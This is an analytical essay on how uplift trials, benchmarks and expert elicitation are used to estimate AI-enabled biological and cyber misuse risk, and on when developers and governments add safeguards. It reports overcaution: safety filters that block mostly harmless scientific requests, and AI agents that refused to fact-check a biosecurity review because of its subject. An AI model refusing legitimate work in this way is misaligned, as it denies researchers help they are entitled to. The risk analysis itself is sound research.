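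The trial's reassuring result may also have become outdated quickly, because models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, up from the actual 5.2% in 2025. In a group of 77, that is a difference of one or two people. If they are right, a repeat of the same size could not reliably detect the change, even if its results were published immediately.

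Nobody knows of a biological attack that AI made possible, so the time between warning and harm can't be measured in this case. The 2025 scores may have been a false alarm or an early warning of a danger that is still developing. The biology case does support using trials to check scores, since the scores alone had led most forecasters to expect far more uplift than the trial found.

These two cases can't show which kind of evidence generally gives better warning. Their results differ, and hacking, unlike biology, has few physical barriers. Even if scores had given good warning in both, a measure that is right half the time would be right in both by luck one time in four. The choice of dates also affects the result. If the endpoint in hacking were the first serious AI-assisted attack instead of the reported rise, the April scores would have come too late, because Anthropic had detected a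 largely automated spying campaign in September 2025.

### Experts before novices

Some biosecurity writers argue that trials with novices would give late warning even if researchers could run them instantly. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should be able to use a model's dangerous abilities before novices can. By the time a trial finds that novices can complete difficult laboratory work, trained people may have been getting dangerous help for months or years. A developer that waits for novice uplift before adding safeguards would add them too late.

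Past cases give the argument some support. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme included people with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. AI might be most useful to someone who lacks only one or two of the necessary skills.

The main reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill large numbers of people if they could. A population of 300 million would include 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would include 0.2 on average. An expert's chance of success would have to be more than 1,500 times a novice's for experts to account for more of the expected attacks. The ratio could be that high if novices almost never succeed, but it would fall quickly if AI made even a few of them capable.

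Experts also have less to gain from AI on work they could already do unaided. Bengio and colleagues describe a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps experts or non-experts, and trial results conflict. In OpenAI's 2024 study, accuracy scores rose more for the PhD group than for the students. In RAND's hacking trial, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants on the easiest attack. Both comparisons are too uncertain to show who benefits first.

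The argument is still a good reason to test experts, since researchers need such trials to check whether experts benefit earlier. One proposed design would have each expert do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without. Half the experts would use AI first, so that practice did not favour either condition. This would usually need fewer people than comparing two equally experienced groups, so researchers might finish sooner if they could find two tasks of equal difficulty.

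### Harm without small beginnings

Waiting for observed harm makes more sense for hacking than for pandemics. Most hacking attacks do limited damage, so a rise in small attacks can prompt people to strengthen their defences before a larger one. Smaller attacks might not come before a pandemic. The first successful attack could be the catastrophe, in which case a count of past attacks would stay at zero until it was too late to prepare.

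Attackers leave traces while they prepare, such as suspicious research or orders for synthetic DNA, so direct measures can sometimes give warning before an attack. But developers can't see what people do with open models, and a single person may need to order very little.

Trials can produce evidence before any attack occurs, but people still have to judge what the results imply. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a new trial in which 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The fivefold uplift only roughly doubled the estimate, presumably because the forecasters thought most of the risk depended on other things. Even so, the increase is an extra one-in-250 chance of a major outbreak in a single year, which could justify strong safeguards.

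### The cost of false alarms

Acting on scores alone would give more time, but it would also restrict models that turn out to be harmless. Righetti is concerned about filters that stop AI from answering ordinary scientific questions, a drawback that will grow as models become more useful to scientists. Hacking poses a similar problem, because defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools and so weaken security.

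Even a fairly accurate filter can block a lot of legitimate work when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten in a million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter catches nine of them while wrongly blocking one in 1,000 of the rest. It would block about 1,000 harmless requests to stop nine dangerous ones, so more than 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

A false alarm is usually easier to reverse than a missed danger. A developer can loosen a filter after a reassuring trial or give trusted researchers wider access. But a delayed medical project can't recover the lost time, and a company may be slow to remove a restriction once it has built one. Still, even a small probability of a harm that could kill many thousands of people can justify a filter that mostly inconveniences scientists. The case is weaker for minor harms, where waiting for better evidence is less dangerous.

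### Models that nobody can recall

A company can tighten a closed model's safeguards after release. Righetti therefore thinks it may be tolerable to wait a few months for a trial, provided misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the possible damage is not too great. He says this reasoning doesn't hold for releases that a developer can't undo. Once people have downloaded an open model, the developer can't withdraw it, even if a trial later finds serious uplift.

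Trials of closed models can give advance notice about open ones, which reach similar abilities later. AISI's reporting suggests that open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies. Active Site's trial took about eight months from the start of laboratory work to publication. At that pace, an open model as capable as the one in the trial could already be available when the results came out. If researchers published an eight-week trial within a month of finishing it, one to three months would remain before the open model arrived, which might not be enough time to prepare.

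Hacking scores already provide this kind of advance notice. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy, a practice network, in all twelve runs, at a median cost of $168. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027 and has urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need internet access and to patch the rest within hours. Nobody was defending the practice network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The NCSC therefore warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

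Some specialised AI tools for biology are open source and can no longer be recalled. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found high misuse potential in 23% of the best-performing tools. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about 14% of the best-performing tools. Another study found safeguards of any kind on only 3% of 375 biological AI tools. Trials of these tools can inform decisions about the next release and about defences such as DNA screening, but they can't keep existing copies away from attackers.

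### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same timing problem when they make rules for AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called it the "evidence dilemma", and Bengio and colleagues make it central to the 2026 edition. AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules that can be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

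The 2026 edition was affected by this delay too. It came out in February 2026 and covered evidence published before December 2025. It mentioned that results were not yet available from a laboratory uplift study with funding from the Frontier Model Forum. This was apparently the Active Site trial, whose results also appeared in February.

The 2025 edition described two kinds of policy that might ease the dilemma. One adds protections when new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. They lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a model does well on every biology benchmark and nobody has run a laboratory trial. The first policy would let the developer release the model without extra protections if it judged the benchmarks insufficient evidence of danger, while the second would not. Much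 of the disagreement about acting early is therefore about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It cites the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence helped delay regulation and protect industry. The tobacco comparison is imperfect, because by 1965 researchers had strong direct evidence that smoking caused cancer, and no such evidence exists for AI and biological attacks. But it illustrates why companies that profit from delay should not alone decide how much evidence is enough.

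Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators start with rules that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules and find substantial room for progress in Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Aguirre and colleagues propose a compatible rule, under which regulators would require developers to report how much uplift their models may provide. If the danger turns out to be small, reporting rules will have been much less of a burden than restrictions, so governments have less reason to wait before adopting them. But reporting alone doesn't protect anyone, and a report that takes a year to prepare could come too late, as the results of a slow trial could.

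### Safeguards added without proof

In 2025, several developers added biology safeguards before anyone had established that their models were dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe three of these decisions:

- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Its tests had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would do so.
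- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability, a level for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. It called this a precaution and said it lacked definitive evidence.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning alert for chemical and biological risk, and the company added further protections.

These decisions relied on more than benchmarks. Anthropic's small uplift trials contributed to its decision on Opus 4, so direct evidence arrived in time, though it was imprecise. The Active Site trial, which included Opus 4, suggests that the protections may have come before novices could get much help in the laboratory. But the trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate, and it did not test trained biologists, so its result doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

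Developers who act when they can't rule out danger don't have to wait for a large trial, but this trigger works only once. After models have passed all the tests that used to rule out danger, every stronger model will meet the same condition, so developers need another measure to decide when the first protections are no longer enough. The rules are also mostly voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but each usually decides for itself whether its tests have ruled out danger.

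Anthropic has since applied a similar approach to AI research. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

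A trigger based on expectations can give more lead time than one based on observations. In this case it may have given little or none, because METR had estimated five days earlier that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before. The company can also partly observe its overall rate of progress, so the decision did not depend on forecasts alone. Outsiders can't easily check what a company expects. A cautious company can use such a trigger to act early, but a less cautious one can delay by forecasting slower progress.

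### Building safeguards before the trial

Righetti argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. He separates the decision to start developing a safeguard from the decision to deploy it. Recent filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that starts only after a trial shows serious uplift would have to delay the model's release or leave the model without the safeguard while engineers build it.

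Suppose a dangerous model will arrive in 12 months, a trial will take eight months to produce results, and a safeguard will take six months to build. If the company waits for the trial results before it starts building, the safeguard will be ready in month 14, two months after the model arrives. If it starts building when the trial starts, the safeguard will be ready in month six, leaving six months to test and improve it.

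Using safeguards early also gives developers time to find out how the safeguards fail. Attacks and customer complaints can expose weaknesses, and engineers can adjust filters to block fewer harmless requests. Righetti wants companies to consider in advance which trial results should lead them to put a safeguard into full use. Agreeing on this beforehand would save time and make it harder for a company to explain away an inconvenient finding.

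Early work on safeguards can be wasted if the danger never appears or takes a different form from the one engineers prepared for. Anthropic's biology filter, built with novices in mind, let through much of trained scientists' work on new toxins. So even developers who build safeguards early still need direct evidence of who is trying to misuse their models and how.

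## Published attempts to link capability scores to harm

Developers who act before trial results arrive have to judge what a capability score implies about harm. Fitting a curve would require years of data on both, and hardly any exist, so researchers who have published such links have relied mostly on expert judgement. The most detailed attempts concern hacking and come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation.

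### Five puzzles and one step of an attack

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examines one step of an imagined cyberattack. In the scenario, a criminal group sends tailored deceptive emails to staff at a large US company, gets into its systems, installs malware, and then steals data or money or demands a ransom. The researchers asked experts how likely the group was to develop and deploy the malware successfully, assuming the emails had already worked. Professional forecasters in another study had put the probability at 25% without AI.

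The capability score came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. Each puzzle has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team needed. The researchers chose five puzzles, with times of 7 minutes, 42 minutes, and roughly 2, 4 and 5.5 hours. For each one, experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest its AI model could solve. They assumed the group had full access to the model's abilities, so the estimates ignore safeguards.

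Murray and colleagues invited 20 experts, and seven answered every question. They then dropped two who had misunderstood the task, which left five. The online workshop lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each puzzle. Experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a first estimate, five discussing it, and two and a half revising it.

The experts thought that the models of early 2025 raised the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. For a model that could solve all of Cybench, they estimated 40% to 65%. The experts had worked in two separate groups, and the groups' estimates differed. For a model that could solve the four-hour puzzle, the final estimates in one group were 55% to 60%, while both remaining members of the other group said 33%.

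The more worried group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other group thought that real malware is messy work with many connected parts, unlike the tidy, isolated puzzles, and that using AI well for such work is a rare skill. More precise Cybench scores would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what the scores imply. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help and recommend evaluations closer to the real harm, such as uplift trials.

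The agreement within each group is weak evidence, since its members heard each other's arguments before giving their final answers. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle, because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Participants made different assumptions about how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve a puzzle reliably or only once.

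Murray and colleagues call the work a "preliminary demonstration", though they also suggest using the curve for indicative estimates about future models. Because the work relied on five people and 15 minutes per puzzle, the general direction of the curve is much more reliable than any number on it.

### From one step to a whole attack

In December 2025 SaferAI extended the approach to complete attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

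1. Choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into parameters that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate each parameter for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using past cases and statistics.
4. Choose an indicator for each parameter, such as a benchmark whose tasks resemble the work involved.
5. Ask experts for the parameter's value at about five levels of capability. The hardest benchmark task that a model can solve more than nine times in ten defines its level.
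6. Combine the estimates into a range for the total harm per year.

For misuse, the parameters fit together like this:

harm per year = N × A × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × D

N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, each p is the chance of completing one step given success at the step before, and D is the damage from a successful attack.

In the fifth step, each expert gives a best guess for each parameter, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their reasons and estimate again. A computer turns these second estimates into probability distributions. It then repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws one value for every parameter from that expert's distributions, and calculates the harm. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the experts are.

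Murray and colleagues considered direct measures as indicators. They decided that uplift trials and red-teaming cost too much and go out of date too quickly, and that incident reports were too scarce. Benchmarks avoid these problems, but the link from test scores to crime then depends entirely on expert opinion, and if the experts share a mistake, nothing else in the method will reveal it.

The researchers tested one reviewer of their no-AI estimates by secretly falsifying three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests the reviewer was paying attention, but someone who catches planted errors may still miss the researchers' unintentional mistakes.

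### One parameter from start to finish

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. In one, skilled criminal groups steal data from small and medium-sized companies and use ransomware to lock the companies' files until they pay. One parameter is the number of attacks each group attempts per year.

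Criminals rarely publish their failures, so the researchers had little data. They made three rough estimates of how many attacks a ten-person group would carry out in a year. They got 150 from the amount of work such a group could manage, 350 from past successes per criminal, and 400 from the income needed to keep a group going. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500, giving most weight to the first estimate.

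The indicator for this parameter was BountyBench, a benchmark made from real software flaws that outsiders had been rewarded for finding. The researchers used an AI model to rank its 47 flaw-finding tasks by difficulty, then converted a system's results into a single level on that ranking. The best system they knew of, based on OpenAI's o3, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, for a total of 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113. They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although it had solved only two of those 14 and three much harder ones.

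The published estimates for attacks per group per year were:

| AI available to the attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Best BountyBench result the researchers had in late 2025 | 71 | 215 | 588 |
| AI that can solve the hardest BountyBench task | 72 | 250 | 712 |

The most likely figure rises by 25% from the first row to the last, a small change compared with the uncertainty about how many attacks groups attempt without AI. When human experts discussed this parameter, some argued that AI could take over the slowest technical work, such as finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them. Others doubted that criminals, whose motives no hacking benchmark measures, would want to attack much more often, since this might attract attention.

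Murray and colleagues estimated the total harm without AI at roughly $102 million a year by multiplying 10 groups, 200 attacks per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely total was $103 million, with a 5th-to-95th percentile range of $9 million to $1.7 billion. For AI that had mastered the benchmarks, the most likely total was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

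The $102 million total is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million total is the peak of a lopsided distribution with a long tail of very high losses, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made no difference. The width of the ranges is more informative, as the top of the late-2025 range is nearly 200 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues hope such models will one day support claims like 90% confidence that an AI model would cause over $1 billion of damage a year, but this one is a long way from that.

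### Experts played by an AI model

The table's figures for attackers with AI came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers had play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They had also approached 43 real experts, and nine agreed to take part. But a single scenario required each expert to make about 50 estimates and repeat them after a discussion, so the nine covered only the ransomware scenario described above. For the other eight scenarios, the estimated effect of AI comes entirely from the simulated experts, although one human expert checked the figures for anything implausible.

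In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human panel expected a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The table may therefore show a smaller rise in attacks than the human experts would have predicted, though nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth.

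Both panels gave some strange answers. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes expected less harm from a more capable model, even though they were told it could do everything the weaker one could.

AI from 2025 appeared to reduce the harm in two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is plausible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the estimates without AI. Cutting off the long tail of high values lowers the average by itself, so part of the apparent reduction is a side effect of the calculation.

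Some of the indicators were also a poor match for their parameters. The researchers used Cybench to estimate how often victims would pay a ransom, because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well criminals could encrypt files. They acknowledge that neither benchmark is ideal for ransom negotiations, and they rightly recommend that nobody use the exact figures to make decisions yet.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one

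SaferAI's researchers presented this work in a forum post, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A critic replied that it would be more accurate to describe a new model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The critic argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the formula, which the organisers chose. The critic also thought the formula left out people's reactions, such as criminals attacking more often if attacks become more profitable and companies spending more on defence if their losses mount.

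The researchers answered that experts find narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert may imagine a different attack. They cited older research in which splitting a question up improved people's estimates. But they conceded that the gain might disappear when they combine the answers. They had not compared the two approaches because they lacked the time and the money to pay experts. They said the main limitation was probably their reliance on two benchmarks, and accepted that a fixed model accounts poorly for changing behaviour.

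The events of autumn 2026 support the critic. The rise in hacking that Britain's cyber agency reported seems to have depended on a new attack tool, cheap open models and resold access. A change in the best score on Cybench or BountyBench would not have revealed any of these. An expert asked a broad question could have taken them into account, but might not have.

SaferAI's best argument for the formula is that it exposes assumptions to criticism. Its researchers cite the first fully probabilistic study of nuclear reactor accidents, which the US regulator published in 1975 and partly rejected in 1979. The study had identified seemingly minor events as the main source of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 began with such events. One weakness of the comparison is that criminals, unlike valves and pumps, change their behaviour when their odds of success improve.

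### Estimates for epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The respondents estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several hypothetical capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

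The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* were for 2028. They come closer than any other published estimate to linking a benchmark result with a catastrophe, but the fivefold increase depends on several capabilities at once and is not the effect of a test score. An expert may also have reasoned that a world with such models would differ from today's in other ways that add to the risk, such as better biological tools or more people who know how to use AI.

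Righetti (2025), in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, takes a different approach that starts from uplift. He used past cases, expert estimates and the frequency of comparable events to build a simple model of attacks by lone individuals. He supposed that AI increased the share of people with science degrees who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. He equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies that the average epidemic would kill about 1.4 million people. With the same probabilities but a tenth as many deaths per epidemic, the estimate would be 1,200 a year.

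Righetti's model takes uplift as its input, so trial results can be applied to it directly. The confidence interval in the Active Site laboratory trial excluded a ten-point gain, and the trial's virus was easier to make than influenza. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not meet his condition, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work.

Halstead and Righetti (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, surveyed experts about programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when the experts assumed that AI with the relevant capability was widely available. Under the same assumption, expected damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about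 which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most. The outcome for 2026, which is almost over, will be a weak test of the forecast, because a year without such an attack would be unsurprising under either estimate.

### Forecasts that met a result

The Active Site trial was a stricter test of expert judgement, because Parry and colleagues had collected forecasts from 77 people. The forecasters expected AI to raise the share of novices who completed the core tasks by 15 percentage points. The trial found no significant effect, and its confidence interval excluded a gain of that size, so chance in a small trial doesn't explain the error. Righetti writes in his essay for METR that the result surprised most of the subject experts and most of the superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events.

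Active Site chose the AI models based on their results on three biology benchmarks, including one about molecular cloning. Yet people with AI did no better at cloning than people without it. A benchmark can therefore be a poor guide to uplift even when it covers the same subject as the task.

Righetti suggests that the trial could have underestimated how much AI can help people outside it. Many participants were probably slow to learn how to use the models well, and other companies may need months to build useful tools on top of a new model. If so, the forecasts may have been closer to AI's real-world effect than to the trial's result. But the forecasters were asked to predict the trial's result, and they overestimated how much AI would help, which makes AI look more dangerous.

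The forecasters who predicted the trial best still disagreed about the wider danger. Their median estimate for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold, compared with 0.005% to 1% for the whole group. A forecaster can be right about how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory without having any special insight into how many people would attempt an attack. Their accuracy on one trial may also owe something to luck, or to a general scepticism about AI that happened to be right in this case.

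The miss casts the most doubt on judgements that infer how much a model will help novices from its biology scores. Righetti's model avoids that inference by starting from the uplift, although everything after that still depends on judgement.

### Checking the benchmarks twice a year

Because of the gap between benchmark scores and trial results, Righetti proposes that researchers run large trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later, each covering several AI models. Developers would still run benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would help check whether those benchmarks were still a good guide. If researchers needed continuous evidence, they could run a single ongoing trial and recruit new participants as new models came out.

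He also questions whether benchmarks are much cheaper than trials. Much of a benchmark's value came from showing that models could not match experts, but models now overtake experts on most new biology benchmarks within months. Developers then have to pay for another benchmark, so the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials are closer than they appear.

The proposal is the most promising of those published, because it would replace some of the guesswork with measurements. Progress would be slow, since two trials a year would produce only four results in two years. In the Active Site trial, the estimate of AI's effect on completing all the core tasks was uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Four results that imprecise could easily fail to show whether uplift rises with benchmark scores, let alone how fast. Larger trials would help, as would results on single steps, which more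 participants complete.

AI would also keep changing between trials, so somebody would still have to judge whether the last result applied to the next model.

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) brings together much of the biology evidence. It draws on hundreds of papers and covers benchmarks, uplift trials, DNA order screening and developers' safety policies. It focuses on what the evaluations measure and how far this is from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, began the review as a primer for new members of his laboratory.

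Cautious safeguards also made Turner's review harder to check. He asked a group of AI agents to check his facts against the papers he had cited, but nearly every model he tried refused at some point because of the subject, so he checked the review by hand.

### Links that wear out

A link between capability scores and harm can be accurate at first and later become inaccurate, most simply because models saturate the benchmark. SaferAI's curves end at the hardest benchmark task its researchers selected, so two models that can solve that task get the same estimate of harm, even if one is much better. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving more than half of the tasks Anthropic ran. The critic of SaferAI's method didn't think benchmark scores were very informative about the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview.

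Switching to a harder benchmark means asking the experts again, which can take up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario. Using several benchmarks for the same parameter would make the link less fragile but multiply the work. Two benchmarks with five levels each would give the experts 25 combinations to consider instead of five.

Changes in training can also weaken the link between a capability score and harm. Members of SaferAI's human panel pointed out that the abilities of older models tended to improve together, so a model that was good at programming was probably also good at negotiating. Developers now rely more on training that rewards correct answers to technical problems, which can make a model much better at science and code without making it more persuasive. As technical skill and persuasiveness stop improving together, a hacking score becomes an even less reliable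 basis for estimating ransom payments.

How people use AI also changes. RAND's hacking trial found few significant effects from chatbots, but a few months later an AI agent solved all of the trial's challenges. An estimate from the trial of how much uplift a given hacking score implies would soon have been wrong. The models had also improved, but an estimate based on chatbot users could not have accounted for the change to agents.

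SaferAI's researchers would like to test their estimates against real attacks. They say that one of their models of skilled criminals predicts that each group will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once AI masters BountyBench, and that security companies should be able to see the increase. But AI, attackers and defences are all changing at once, so a rise in attacks could have many causes. The researchers therefore think uplift trials offer a cleaner test, and they want to publish predictions before the next hacking trials begin.
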